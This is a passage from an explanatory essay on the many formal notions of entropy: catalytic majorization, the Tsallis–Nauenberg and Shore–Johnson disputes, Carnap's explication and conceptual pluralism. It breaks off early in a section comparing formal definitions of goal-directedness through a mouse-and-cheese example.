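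The faulty printer from the second section turned our source into one with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. We would like to convert this into the source with probabilities 2/5, 2/5, 1/10 and 1/10. The two largest probabilities of the first add up to 0.75, and those of the second to 0.8, so the first doesn't majorize the second and the change is impossible. Now add an independent biased coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. The table gives the sums of the largest probabilities for each source together with the coin:

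| Number of outcomes | Printer's output and coin | Target source and coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

The left column is never smaller, so the change is possible, and the coin comes out with the bias it had before.

Majorization is therefore too strict once we allow catalysts, but some limits remain. No change of this kind lowers any Rényi entropy of positive order, and Rényi entropies add up for independent systems. The catalyst contributes the same amount before and after, so we can subtract it. This leaves one condition for each positive order, that the system's own Rényi entropy must not fall.

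We have to check the whole range of orders, because one inequality can hold while another fails. Changing our original four-letter source into the target would lower the Shannon entropy from 1.75 to 1.72 bits, and the reverse change would lower the min-entropy from 1.32 bits to 1, so no catalyst can bring about either change.

The same thing happens with a heat bath. Weilenmann and colleagues report, from earlier work on catalysts, a family of free energies, one for each order from 0 upwards, none of which can increase. A small system therefore obeys many second laws. When a system is at the bath's temperature, all these free energies have the same value. In very large systems, the case Clausius knew, one of them is enough to determine how much work a change takes.

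### Where one formula splits into three

If thermodynamic and Shannon entropy were a single concept, they should also agree for systems with memory. Thurner, Corominas-Murtra and Hanel (2017), in *The three faces of entropy for complex systems*, tested this by separating three ideas:

- **Information rate:** how many bits per step we need to record what a process does.
- **Extensive entropy:** a quantity that doubles when the system doubles, as thermodynamics requires.
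- **Maximum-entropy function:** what we have to maximise, as Jaynes did, to find the most likely frequencies.

For independent throws of a die, all three entropies are −Σ p log p. The number of likely sequences grows exponentially with the number of throws, so its logarithm is extensive. Counting the orders in which a given set of results can occur gives the same formula, as does calculating the average length of the best code. Thurner and colleagues conclude that the three share a formula because ideal gases, simple sources of messages and repeated sampling all amount to independent draws.

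In a Pólya urn, we draw a ball, return it and add more balls of the same colour, so every draw makes that colour more likely. If the urn starts with one red and one blue ball and we add two extra balls each time, it holds 19 red balls out of 20 after nine reds in a row. If red keeps coming up, each draw becomes less informative, and 1,000 reds in a row take only about 6 bits to describe, compared with 1,000 bits for 1,000 flips of a fair coin.

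In such runs the three ideas lead to different formulas. The information rate shrinks towards zero, roughly as (log N)/N after N draws. By Thurner and colleagues' estimate, the number of likely histories in our example grows only as the square root of N, so its logarithm is not extensive, meaning that it does not grow in proportion to N. To get an extensive quantity, we have to use Tsallis's formula at order −1, although few people would choose a negative order to measure uncertainty. The maximum-entropy function becomes −Σ log p, in which the logarithms are not weighted by the probabilities.

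The three formulas differ only in runs where one colour takes an early lead. In other runs, the draws eventually behave as if they were independent, and the formulas coincide again.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether Jaynes's method is valid for such systems. Hanel, Thurner and Gell-Mann (2014), in *How multiplicity determines entropy*, argue that it is, provided we can separate the number of ways a result can occur from a term for the constraints. The function we maximise then comes from counting the histories of the particular process, and it may not be Shannon's.

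Different entropy formulas can give nearly the same value. Thurner and colleagues also studied a ball that bounces down a staircase, landing on a random lower step each time, and restarts from a random step when it reaches the bottom. The maximum-entropy function for this process violates almost all of Khinchin's conditions. For example, it is zero when the ball visits all the steps equally often, which can happen only if the ball starts at the top and touches every step on every run. Yet on a long staircase, this function and the information rate are both about 1 plus half the natural logarithm of the number of steps, in nats.

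## Why is the Tsallis entropy disputed in physics?

When one colour takes over a Pólya urn, Tsallis entropy still grows in proportion to the system's size, but Shannon entropy does not. Tsallis and others argue that many physical systems with strongly linked parts behave like this, and that his entropy should replace the usual one for these systems. Critics reply that this would break basic laws of thermodynamics, or that it builds assumptions unsupported by data into the results.

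### From the entropy to a power law

With a fixed average energy, Jaynes's method gives probabilities proportional to e^(−βE), so every extra unit of energy cuts the probability by the same factor. Some measured distributions fall much more slowly, roughly as a power of the energy, and maximizing the Tsallis entropy can produce these.

The calculation first needs a definition of "average". Tsallis used the ordinary one in 1988, and a 1991 version used the sum of p^q E. Since 1998 the standard choice has been the escort average, which weights each energy by p^q / Σ p^q. *Introduction to Nonextensive Statistical Mechanics and Thermodynamics* explains that the ordinary average can lead to infinite quantities when the distribution has heavy tails, and that the 1991 version gave distributions that depended on where the zero of the energy scale was set.

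Let U be the escort average. We want the probabilities that maximise

(1 − Σ p^q)/(q − 1) − a Σ p − b Σ p^q (E − U) / Σ p^q.

The constants a and b hold the total probability at 1 and the average energy at U. We set the derivative with respect to each p to zero. In the last term, the numerator is zero at the solution, so changes in the denominator have no effect. With β = b/Σ p^q, this leaves

p^(q−1) [1 − (1 − q) β (E − U)] = the same constant for every state,

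and therefore

p ∝ [1 − (1 − q) β (E − U)]^(1/(1−q)).

As q approaches 1, this distribution becomes the usual exponential. For q above 1 it has a power-law tail, and for q below 1 the probability is zero beyond a certain energy. At q = 3/2, if we measure energy from zero and rescale β to absorb U, the probability is proportional to (1 + βE/2)^(−2). A state with βE = 20 then has 1/121 of the probability of a state with zero energy, compared with about two billionths under the exponential.

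With the ordinary average, the same steps give this distribution at q = 1/2 instead of q = 3/2. A value of q therefore means little unless we know which average was used.

### Why long-range forces?

In an ordinary gas, forces fade quickly with distance, so doubling the gas doubles its energy. Gravity reaches much further, and in a body of fixed density, the gravitational energy per particle grows as the number of particles to the power 2/3. With a thousand times as many particles, the energy per particle is a hundred times as large. The usual theory relies on splitting a system into nearly independent parts, and we can't do that with such a body.

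Tsallis also argues from the number of possible states, W. If the parts are so strongly linked that W grows only as N², where N is the number of particles, then ln W is 2 ln N, which isn't proportional to N. The Tsallis entropy of order 1/2 is 2(√W − 1), or 2(N − 1), which is nearly proportional to N. In general, if W grows as N^ρ, the Tsallis entropy of order 1 − 1/ρ is nearly proportional to N.

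That order is always below 1, but with the escort average, a power-law tail needs an order above 1. The two arguments therefore need not lead to the same index. Tsallis allows for this by letting the entropy's order be a function of q, such as 2 − q.

The best-known evidence comes from simulated rotators, which behave like compass needles that all influence one another equally. When started in certain ways, they stay for a long time in a state other than the usual equilibrium, and larger groups of rotators stay there longer. Their velocities don't follow a bell curve, and Tsallis and colleagues report that the distribution approaches the form derived above. They describe this evidence as a very strong suggestion, not a proof.

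### Can systems with different q share a temperature?

In 2003, Nauenberg, in *A critique of q-entropy for thermal statistics*, argued that the theory can't account for temperature. Two bodies in contact exchange energy until their total entropy stops rising. With Shannon's entropy, this happens when both have the same temperature T, where 1/T is the rate at which entropy rises with energy. The product term in the Tsallis rule changes the condition. If both bodies have the same q, and k = 1, the quantity that becomes equal is

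T × [1 + (1 − q) S].

We could call this the temperature instead. Nauenberg pointed out that doing so amounts to using the Rényi entropy, because its rate of change with energy contains this factor. But if the two bodies have different values of q, no rule gives their combined entropy, so we can't say when they are in equilibrium. A normal thermometer has q = 1, so it couldn't measure the temperature of a body with q = 3/2. Nauenberg concluded that q must be the same for everything, and since ordinary matter has q = 1, q must always be 1.

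He also objected that the theory makes particles correlated even when they exert no forces on each other. At q = 3/2, a particle with βE = 2 has a relative probability of 1/4. If two such particles were independent, the relative probability that both have that energy would be 1/16, but the formula for the pair gives 1/9.

Tsallis replied in *Comment on "Critique of q-entropy for thermal statistics" by M. Nauenberg* that these arguments assume weak coupling between the parts. With long-range forces, the energy per particle grows without limit, however small the force between two particles is. In a simulation he described, a thermometer of 50 ordinary rotators was put in contact with a system of 100,000 long-range rotators in their long-lived state. The thermometer settled at the large system's temperature, not at the value for ordinary equilibrium.

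Nauenberg (2003), in *Reply to C. Tsallis's "Comment on Critique of q-entropy for thermal statistics"*, answered that the simulation defined temperature as twice the average kinetic energy per rotator, which is only justified if the usual statistics hold. Nobody had calculated the system's entropy or how it changes with energy. This objection seems right, because the simulation shows that the thermometer and the large system reach the same kinetic energy per rotator, but not that the Tsallis entropy determines that value.

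Tsallis and Nauenberg also disagreed about radiation in a hot cavity, whose energy density is proportional to T⁴, where T is the temperature. Tsallis said that any distribution that depends only on the ratio of frequency to temperature keeps this law. Nauenberg replied that in a non-extensive theory the energy density must also depend on the cavity's volume V. If it varies as V^(δ/3), thermodynamics requires it to vary as T^(4+δ), so the T⁴ law holds only if δ = 0.

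The usual theory can still work for systems with long-range forces. Nauenberg gives the example of stars. Gravity holds them together, but astrophysicists model them successfully by applying the usual theory to each small region.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Nauenberg limited his critique to thermal equilibrium, and Tsallis and colleagues say that their distribution for q other than 1 describes a long-lived or stationary state, not thermal equilibrium. The Tsallis entropy still lacks the link to heat and temperature that Clausius's definition requires.

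### Is q derived or only fitted?

The Tsallis entropy has a free parameter, q, which makes it easier to match data, and critics complain that researchers often choose q only after seeing the distribution. *Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions with Biases not Warranted by the Data* (Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues, 2013) asks why anyone who already knows the full distribution needs to maximise an entropy. *Single Molecule Data Analysis* (2016) adds that fitting q uses the data twice, once to choose the entropy and once to constrain it.

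Tsallis (2014), in *Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shore and Johnson Axioms for Wide Classes*, admits that q is often fitted to data, because calculating it requires exact knowledge of the microscopic dynamics. He compares this to planetary orbits, which astronomers fit to observations even though Newton's mechanics explains their shape. The Tsallis entropy has less independent support than Newton's laws, which weakens the comparison.

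He also lists cases where theory determines q. For cold atoms held in a lattice of laser light, q = 1 + 44 E_R/U₀, where U₀ is the depth of the lattice and E_R is the energy an atom gains by recoiling from one photon. At a depth of 100 recoil energies, q is 1.44. For the logistic map, a simple equation that can produce chaos, q is about 0.2445 at the point where chaos begins. Nauenberg regards the logistic map as irrelevant to his critique because it isn't a system in thermal equilibrium.

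Even a well-fitted power law doesn't single out the Tsallis entropy. Suppose every event in an experiment has an ordinary exponential distribution of energy, βe^(−βE), but β varies from event to event and is itself exponentially distributed with mean β₀. Averaging over the events gives

β₀ / (1 + β₀E)²,

which has the same form as the Tsallis distribution with q = 3/2. Something similar may happen when protons collide at high energies. The particles that emerge fit Tsallis distributions with q between 1.05 and 1.10, and in the account of Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, the apparent temperature varies between collisions.

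### Does maximising the Tsallis entropy add unwarranted bias?

Pressé and colleagues argue that the Tsallis entropy violates one of Shore and Johnson's conditions for consistent inference, none of which involves heat or temperature. That condition requires the same answer whether we treat independent systems separately or jointly. The other conditions require the answer to be unique, not to depend on how we label or describe the states, and to be the same whether we treat separate groups of states one at a time or together.

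Two coins illustrate the problem. Suppose all we know is that each lands heads 70% of the time. Maximising each entropy with ordinary averages gives these probabilities:

| Result | Shannon | Tsallis, order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Only the first heads | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Only the second heads | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Both tails | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Maximizing Shannon's entropy makes the coins independent, so both land tails 9% of the time. If we maximize the Tsallis entropy of order 2 instead, learning that one coin landed tails lowers the chance of tails on the other from 30% to about 17%, although we had no information connecting them. At order 1/2, learning this slightly raises the chance of tails on the other, and both coins land tails about 10% of the time.

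The Rényi entropy of order 2 is maximized by the same distribution, so it produces the same link even though it is additive. Additivity therefore doesn't remove the bias. *Overcoming the Artificial Biases for the Nonadditive q-Entropy* (2018) accepts that the Tsallis entropy has this bias and tries to correct it.

Pressé and colleagues would keep Shannon's entropy and put any connection between systems into the constraints or into a prior distribution. For example, maximizing Shannon's entropy with the average of ln x held fixed gives a power law. *A maximum entropy framework for non-exponential distributions* (2015) takes a similar approach, using an energy-like term that doesn't grow in proportion to the system's size.

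Tsallis objects that the logarithmic constraint gives 1/x^η, whose total probability over all positive x is infinite for every η. That is true, but the total is finite for η above 1 if x has a smallest positive value, as it does when x is a positive whole number. He also warns that we can always find a constraint that makes a given entropy produce a given distribution. The warning is fair, but it applies equally to someone who can choose both q and the kind of average.

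Tsallis's main reply is that Shore and Johnson's conditions suit systems whose parts can be described without describing their interactions. In a chain of quantum magnets at a critical point, we can know the state of the whole chain exactly, with zero entropy, while the state of any block of it remains uncertain. Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues (2015), in *Reply to C. Tsallis' Comment*, answer that the conditions allow correlations of any strength, as long as they come from the data or the prior. In their view, whether entropy grows in proportion to a system's size is a result of inference, and we shouldn't choose the formula to guarantee it.

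Supporters of Tsallis statistics haven't always rejected these conditions. *Constraints and relative entropies in nonextensive statistical mechanics* used them to argue for the escort average, but *Generalized molecular chaos hypothesis and H-theorem* (2009) later argued that Shore and Johnson's theorem doesn't apply to strongly correlated systems.

Jizba and Korbel take a third position, arguing that Shore and Johnson's proof assumes more than its stated conditions. If we already know that two systems are independent, we only have to compare distributions that keep them independent. Hill numbers multiply for these, so at every order the best joint distribution is the product of the best separate ones. But the proof also assumes independence when the data contain no information about an interaction, even though one may exist.

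Their best example uses two qubits, which are quantum systems with two basic states each. Qubits can be entangled, meaning connected in a way that no mixture of separate states can reproduce. Suppose we know only that a certain measurement on the pair averages 0.45, and we consider mixtures of four entangled states. Such a mixture is itself entangled only if one of the four has a weight above 1/2. Maximizing the quantum version of Shannon's entropy gives a largest weight of 0.526, which implies entanglement. But weights of 0.45, 0.275, 0.275 and 0 also fit the measurement, without entanglement. Maximizing the Tsallis entropy of order 2 gives a largest weight of 0.475, which implies no entanglement.

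So Shannon's entropy can also lead to a link that the data don't require. Other orders aren't neutral either. In the coin example, choosing an order other than 1 meant choosing the sign and strength of a link, and that choice needs its own evidence.

Recent work mostly accepts the wider family. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) advises practitioners to drop Shannon's form when they can't assume that separate systems are independent, and gives examples from economics and ecology. Korbel's *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* recommends choosing an entropy according to the system's structure and physical properties. Korbel helped to develop the wider family, so this recommendation isn't an independent verdict on the dispute.

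### Lesche's stability test

Bernard Lesche proposed a test that favours the Tsallis entropy over Rényi's. As Tsallis and colleagues state it, a small enough change in the probabilities must change the entropy by only a small fraction of its maximum, no matter how many outcomes there are. Lesche argued that a quantity we can measure must pass, since we never know probabilities exactly. The Tsallis entropy passes at every positive order, and Rényi's generally fails at orders other than 1.

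For instance, take 2^1000 equally likely outcomes and move 1% of the total probability to one of them:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon (bits) | 1,000 | about 990 |
| Rényi, order 2 (bits) | 1,000 | about 13.3 |
| Tsallis, order 2 | almost exactly 1 | 0.9999 |

The Rényi entropy loses nearly all its value, and the relative loss would be larger with more outcomes. Tsallis and colleagues take this as one reason to prefer the Tsallis entropy in thermodynamics.

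But the two entropies convert into each other exactly, so the test can't show that one contains better information about the distribution. The Tsallis entropy passes here because very different distributions can all have values close to 1. Ten thousand equally likely outcomes also have a Tsallis entropy of 0.9999, although 2^1000 is a far larger number. The change also matters for some purposes. Someone guessing the outcome once now has a 1% chance of success instead of practically none, and the Rényi entropy is useful partly because it is sensitive to this difference.

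Tsallis statistics also partly fails the test. The Tsallis entropy is stable, but the escort average that the theory uses with it is not. At order 2, this average gives almost all its weight to the outcome that received the extra 1%. If that outcome has an unusually high energy, the average energy jumps close to that value.

### What the uniqueness theorems leave open

In his reply to Nauenberg, Tsallis also cited the theorems that derive his entropy from modified versions of Shannon's and Khinchin's conditions. He later added Enciso and Tempesta's theorem that the Tsallis entropy is the only one that is a sum over outcomes, includes Shannon's as a special case, and lets us calculate the combined entropy of two independent systems from their separate entropies.

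These theorems explain why the Tsallis entropy belongs in a family with Shannon's, but they don't determine which q a gas has or whether the gas obeys their conditions. The same is true of Shannon's own theorem. Physicists can use his formula for heat because they can check its link to dQ/T by measuring heat and temperature, and no proof about how uncertainty should combine could establish that link.

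The most useful evidence for the Tsallis entropy would be a value of q, calculated in advance, that predicts a new measurement. The cold atoms come closest to providing this, because their q depends on a lattice depth that experimenters can set. But the atoms' dynamics already give the distribution, so a successful prediction would support the dynamics whether or not we describe the distribution as maximizing the Tsallis entropy.

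## When is having several concepts under one name acceptable?

Pressé and colleagues want one entropy for all inference, while Korbel would choose an entropy to suit each kind of system. They disagree partly about physics and partly about whether one vague idea can have several exact versions, a question philosophers of science were debating long before Tsallis's work on entropy.

### Carnap's explication

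Rudolf Carnap, a German-born philosopher, spent much of his career replacing vague concepts with exact ones. From 1945 he called this explication. The vague concept is the explicandum and its replacement is the explicatum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* lists four qualities he wanted in a replacement:

1. Exactness: it belongs to a clear language with definite rules, often a mathematical one.
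2. Similarity: it still does the jobs people needed the old concept for.
3. Fruitfulness: it helps us state laws or connect the subject to established theories.
4. Simplicity: if several candidates do equally well on the other three, we take the simplest.

These criteria are matters of degree, and they can conflict. When biologists stopped counting whales as fish, their concept became less similar to the everyday one but more useful for biology. Shannon's entropy does well on all four criteria. For example, it agrees with the ordinary judgement that a fair die is more uncertain than a fair coin, and the coding theorems make it fruitful.

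Carnap's main example was confirmation. He found two exact concepts behind scientists' statements that evidence confirms a theory. Evidence confirms a hypothesis absolutely if the hypothesis is then more probable than some threshold, such as 90%. It confirms the hypothesis incrementally if it makes the hypothesis more probable than before. A positive screening test that raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 1% to 10% confirms the diagnosis incrementally but not absolutely. Testimony that lowers the probability of a suspect's guilt from 99% to 95% leaves guilt absolutely confirmed, even though it is evidence of innocence.

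Confusing incremental with absolute confirmation leads to a paradox, which Carl Hempel published in 1945. In one version, yesterday's rain confirms the statement "it rained yesterday and the bus will be late", because part of that statement has turned out true. Whatever confirms a statement also confirms its consequences, and this one implies that the bus will be late. So yesterday's rain confirms that the bus will be late, and the same argument works for any two statements. The step from the rain to the combined statement is valid only for incremental confirmation, and the step from there to the bus is valid only for absolute confirmation. Carnap needed two replacements to remove the paradox, and he admitted that he had mixed them up in parts of his book's first edition.

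Georg Brun, a philosopher in Bern, says it is generally recognised that a concept can have more than one adequate explication, and that none is the single correct one. The Institute Vienna Circle's *Georg Brun*, a notice of a lecture he gave in 2025, attributes this point to Carnap, though the Stanford Encyclopedia says Carnap hardly discussed it explicitly. It still follows from Carnap's method, because a replacement for a concept can be better for one purpose and worse for another. *Explication as a basis for conceptual pluralism* (Brun, 2026) asks when having several explications of a concept amounts to pluralism. Having several isn't enough, since some may just be poor attempts.

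Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the imprecision of ordinary language and disappear when we state them exactly. The paradox of confirmation supports his reply. But someone who asks how uncertain we are about tomorrow's weather isn't confused, and might fairly complain if they were given five formulas. Building on Wittgenstein, *Pluralist conceptual engineering* (2025) suggests that if a word names a family of concepts, adding a member need not change the topic. We then need some way to tell a family from a collection of unrelated concepts.

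### For and against pluralism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) uses biological species as a standard example. Biologists group organisms by ancestry, by who breeds with whom, or by ecological role, and the groupings don't match. Pluralists hold that several can be equally valid because they serve different research interests.

Hasok Chang defends a strong form of this view. He argues that scientists should actively maintain several systems of practice in the same field, because different systems produce different valuable results and can also produce results together. For example, engineers compressing files need Shannon's entropy, and cryptographers making keys need the min-entropy. The concepts are also useful together, since one proof that Shannon's entropy becomes the relevant measure for long sequences works by letting the order of a Rényi entropy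 approach 1.

David Ludwig's work on objectivity gives a reason not to keep several concepts under one name. "Objective" can mean that a claim grasps real objects, that a researcher is detached from personal interests, or that a community has procedures to reduce individual bias. Ludwig suggests that when one word covers such different things, we may do better to discuss each one directly. Having several meanings can be a sign that a concept is no longer coherent. It can also cause practical problems. Some conservationists complain that disorder in species classification makes it harder to halt the loss of biodiversity.

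Sandra Mitchell distinguishes competitive from compatible pluralism. In competitive pluralism, researchers keep several accounts only until they know which is right. In compatible pluralism, the accounts describe different parts of a complex subject, so we have no reason to expect one to replace the others. Chang could be right about some words and Ludwig about others, so we have to find out which of them is right about a given word.

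### Computable functions and normal numbers

In the 1930s, mathematicians wanted an exact definition of a function that a person could calculate by following rules mechanically, and they soon had three. Recursive functions are built from simple operations, such as adding 1, by a few fixed rules, one of which allows an open-ended search for a number. Alonzo Church's lambda calculus rewrites expressions by substituting one into another. Alan Turing's imaginary machines read and write symbols on a tape, one square at a time.

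By 1937, Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing had proved that all three cover the same functions. The proofs translate one definition into another. For example, we can code everything about a Turing machine at a given moment, including the symbols on its tape, as a single number. Each step of the machine is then a simple calculation on that number, so a recursive function can imitate the machine. In the other direction, a Turing machine can carry out each rule for building recursive functions.

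The primitive recursive functions, an earlier candidate for defining computability, use similar rules but lack the open-ended search. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann published a function that a person could in principle calculate by following rules, but that grows too fast to be primitive recursive. Mathematicians therefore stopped treating primitive recursion as a candidate for computability in general, which ended this case of competitive pluralism.

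At the other extreme, some definitions share only a word. In mathematics, a line normal to a surface meets it at a right angle. In a normal number, all digits turn up equally often in the long run, and so do all blocks of digits of the same length. No theorem converts one definition into the other, and nobody argues about which is the correct meaning of "normal".

The entropies fall between these cases. They aren't equivalent, since two of them can rank the same pair of sources differently, but exact theorems connect them. Rényi and Tsallis entropies of the same order come close to the computability case, because each can be computed from the other and they always rank distributions the same way. When we use either one to rank distributions, only the choice of order affects the result.

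### Five tests

The theorems about entropy suggest five tests for whether several definitions form a legitimate family. The tests are a proposal based on this one case, and neither Carnap nor Chang put them forward.

1. The definitions take a common kind of input, so we can apply them to the same object and compare the results.
2. For each definition, there is a list of conditions that it alone meets. Otherwise, anyone could add a formula.
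3. Conversions or limits connect the definitions. Normal lines and normal numbers have none.
4. Each definition is the right one for some task that we can describe without mentioning the definition.
5. Where the definitions disagree, we can explain why. Without an explanation, the disagreement may mean that one of them is mistaken, as with the primitive recursive functions.

Here is how the entropies score, with the min-entropy counted among Rényi's:

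| Test | Clausius | Shannon | Rényi | Tsallis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common input | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Singling-out conditions | Strong | Strong | Fair | Fair |
| Conversions or limits | Fair | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| A task of its own | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak, except at order 2 |
| Disagreements explained | Fair | Strong | Strong | Fair |

Clausius's entropy differs most from the others in its input, which is heat and temperature. We can apply the other formulas to a gas only after we have a model of its molecules and their probabilities. For a body in equilibrium, we can then convert Shannon's entropy in nats to Clausius's by multiplying it by Boltzmann's constant. Outside equilibrium, a small system can have two thermodynamic entropies, one for the work it takes to prepare the system and another for the work we can extract from it.

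Rényi's and Tsallis's conditions are only moderately convincing, because they leave the order open. They single out a formula only after we have chosen a kind of average or a power of p for the weights, and someone who doesn't already want the formula might choose neither. Campbell's coding theorem independently supports Rényi's average, but the weights p^q have a similar justification only when q is a whole number of draws.

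The score for conversions also needs a qualification, because although Shannon's entropy is a limit of the others, we can't calculate it from the entropy of any one other order. A fair coin and a source with probabilities 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 both have a sum of squares of 1/2, so both have an order-2 Rényi entropy of 1 bit. But their Shannon entropies are 1 and 1.25 bits.

If we know the entropies of all orders, we can recover the probabilities in a distribution, though not which outcome has which. For the source just mentioned, the min-entropy gives the largest probability, 2/3. Subtracting (2/3)^α from Σ p^α leaves 2 × (1/6)^α. The rate at which this remainder shrinks as α grows gives the next probability, 1/6, and the factor 2 shows that two outcomes have it. The same procedure works for any finite list of probabilities. Since each order gives partial information about the same distribution,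 the entropies are more strongly connected than they would be by a shared name or a similar formula.

The Tsallis entropy has few clear uses. Ecologists use it at order 2, but at other orders it mostly gives the same information as the Rényi entropy on a different scale, and physicists dispute whether it is needed to describe any physical system.

The order explains most disagreements, because it controls how much rare outcomes count. It doesn't explain why two physicists studying the same system would choose different values of q. For Clausius's and Shannon's entropies, part of the explanation is that several quantities are equal when draws are independent but differ in strongly linked systems such as Pólya urns. How far this applies to bodies held together by long-range forces is still in dispute.

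The tests come from entropy, so we expect entropy to do well on them, and we should also try them on other concepts. Carnap's two concepts of confirmation both take a hypothesis, some evidence and a probability measure as input. If we know the hypothesis's prior probability, we can convert either concept's value into the other's. Absolute confirmation suits a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient, and incremental confirmation suits one asking what a test result adds. The two concepts disagree when the prior probability is very high or very low.

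The conditions for incremental confirmation are the weak point because they don't determine whether to measure an increase in probability as a difference or as a ratio. The two measures can disagree about which increase is greater. An increase from 1% to 10% is tenfold but only 9 percentage points, while an increase from 50% to 90% is less than twofold but 40 points.

The case for a shared name is much weaker for the three meanings of "objective" than for the Rényi entropies. One meaning applies to claims, another to a researcher's attitude and the third to a community's procedures, so they don't take the same kind of input, and there is no way to convert one into another. Ludwig's advice to discuss them separately seems right for "objective", though it would be a mistake for the Rényi entropies.

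### Is Shannon's the real entropy?

One could still argue that Shannon's entropy is the real concept and the rest are variants. It has the simplest chain rule, and the Rényi and Tsallis entropies both reduce to it at order 1. It is also the entropy that matters for long sequences when we can tolerate rare failures.

Jaynes extended this view to heat. According to Gaudenzi, he accepted that finding the same formula in physics and communication theory doesn't prove the two are connected, and that we need a viewpoint from which the two entropies are the same concept. His viewpoint was that both measure what we don't know about a system, given how we have chosen to describe it.

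Gibbs's puzzle about mixing gases supports him. Suppose half a mole of one gas fills the left half of a container, and half a mole of another fills the right half at the same temperature and pressure. When we remove the partition, each gas doubles its volume, and the total entropy rises by R ln 2, or 5.76 joules per kelvin. If both halves hold the same gas, the entropy doesn't rise. The increase is the same however similar the two gases are, as long as we can tell them apart. We can get work out of the mixing only if we have some way to separate the gases, such as a filter that lets through only one of them. So thermodynamic entropy depends on which differences we can detect and use, much as Shannon's depends on which outcomes we distinguish.

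But this is no reason to prefer Shannon's formula, because every Rényi entropy depends on the description in the same way. Shannon entropy is a limit of the other Rényi entropies, but that doesn't make it more real than they are. The min-entropy is also a limit of the family, and nobody treats the other orders as variants of it. Shannon's value is also not a good enough guide for a single guess at a password, as we saw with the lottery, and we would expect it to be if the other entropies were just variants of Shannon's.

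Another monist could choose a different formula. *Logical Entropy* (Ellerman, 2022) defines information in terms of distinctions and presents logical entropy, 1 − Σ p², as its direct measure. This is the Tsallis entropy of order 2. Suppose someone rolls a die and tells us only whether the result was in the group 1–3, in the group 4–5, or a 6. Of the 36 ordered pairs of faces, 9 + 4 + 1 = 14 have both faces in the same group. The report distinguishes the other 22, so its logical entropy is 22/36, or 11/18. Its Shannon entropy is 1.459 bits, the average number of binary digits needed per roll when we encode long series of rolls.

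Counting separated pairs and counting digits are both reasonable ways to make "information" exact. Carnap's method allows both, and a monist needs a further argument to show that we meant one of them all along.

### Is it all majorization?

Majorization is a better candidate for a single underlying concept. If one distribution majorizes another, the first is no more uncertain than the second under every Rényi and Tsallis entropy of positive order. Majorization also doesn't require us to choose an order or a formula.

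The sum of a distribution's k largest probabilities is the best chance of finding the right outcome within k guesses, so one distribution majorizes another exactly when a guesser can do at least as well with it for every k. Majorization is therefore agreement among many guessing tasks, one for each k.

Majorization can't rank the lottery against four equally likely outcomes, because the lottery is easier to guess in one attempt but harder to guess within three. Someone choosing a password system has to rank such pairs. Majorization also doesn't give amounts, such as how many digits to store or how many fair bits to extract.

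Majorization also admits too many measures. The chance of failing within two guesses, for example, respects majorization but isn't a function of any single Rényi entropy. If we accepted every measure that respects majorization, we would have no reason to prefer the useful ones. And once we allow catalysts, majorization forbids changes that are possible. It helps with disagreements because it explains when the entropies in the family must agree, but it can't replace those entropies.

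### Is the shared name an accident?

In the version of the story Gaudenzi quotes, von Neumann's first reason for the name "entropy" was that statistical mechanics already used Shannon's function under that name. His remark about winning debates came second, so the most sceptical reading, that the name came from a joke, leaves out his first reason.

Gaudenzi reports that Tribus and McIrvine thought von Neumann gave this advice in the serious hope of clarifying Clausius's concept, while Denbigh thought he had done science a disservice. Other evidence also suggests that von Neumann was serious. *Why von Neumann rejected Carnap's dualism of information concepts* (Köhler, 2001) describes a private discussion in Princeton in 1952 in which von Neumann argued against treating concepts like information separately from physics. Carnap, who had taken the separation for granted, was so taken aback that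 he withheld a study on information from publication.

In *Entropy, Information and Szilard's Paradox*, Jauch and Baron (1972) define entropy as a general mathematical concept that is useful in both thermodynamics and information theory. But they think the similar formulas have misled many authors into treating thermodynamic and information-theoretic entropy as the same thing.

The story of how Shannon chose the name "entropy" matters less than it seems to. He had considered "uncertainty", and if he had used that name, the results that link his quantity to thermodynamic entropy and to Rényi's entropies would still hold.

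The shared name does cause mistakes, though. It can lead people to expect messages to obey a second law, or to quote an entropy without saying which one. A security standard that requires 100 bits of entropy in a key should specify min-entropy, because a key can have more than 100 bits of Shannon entropy and still be easy to guess.

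## How do the formal definitions of goal-directedness differ?

The seven formal definitions of goal-directedness below take different inputs and can rank the same systems in opposite orders, so anyone who calls a system goal-directed should specify which definition they mean. We can see this with a mouse that starts in the middle of a cage, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it steps left or right. Its utility is +1 if it reaches the cheese and −1 if it misses. This is the running example in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), where the mouse reaches the cheese with probability 0.8.

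### Comparing results with chance

The simplest approach is to ask how hard the result would be to get by luck. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way of measuring how many there are. He then finds the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved:

optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good).

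Yudkowsky's formula gives an outcome about 20 bits if only one in a million possible outcomes is at least as good. The mouse has two possible outcomes. If it reaches the cheese, half of the outcomes are at least as good, which gives 1 bit. If it misses, both are at least as good, which gives 0 bits. The formula scores a single outcome, but we can average the scores over many trials. The mouse reaches the cheese in 80% of trials, so its average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 bits.

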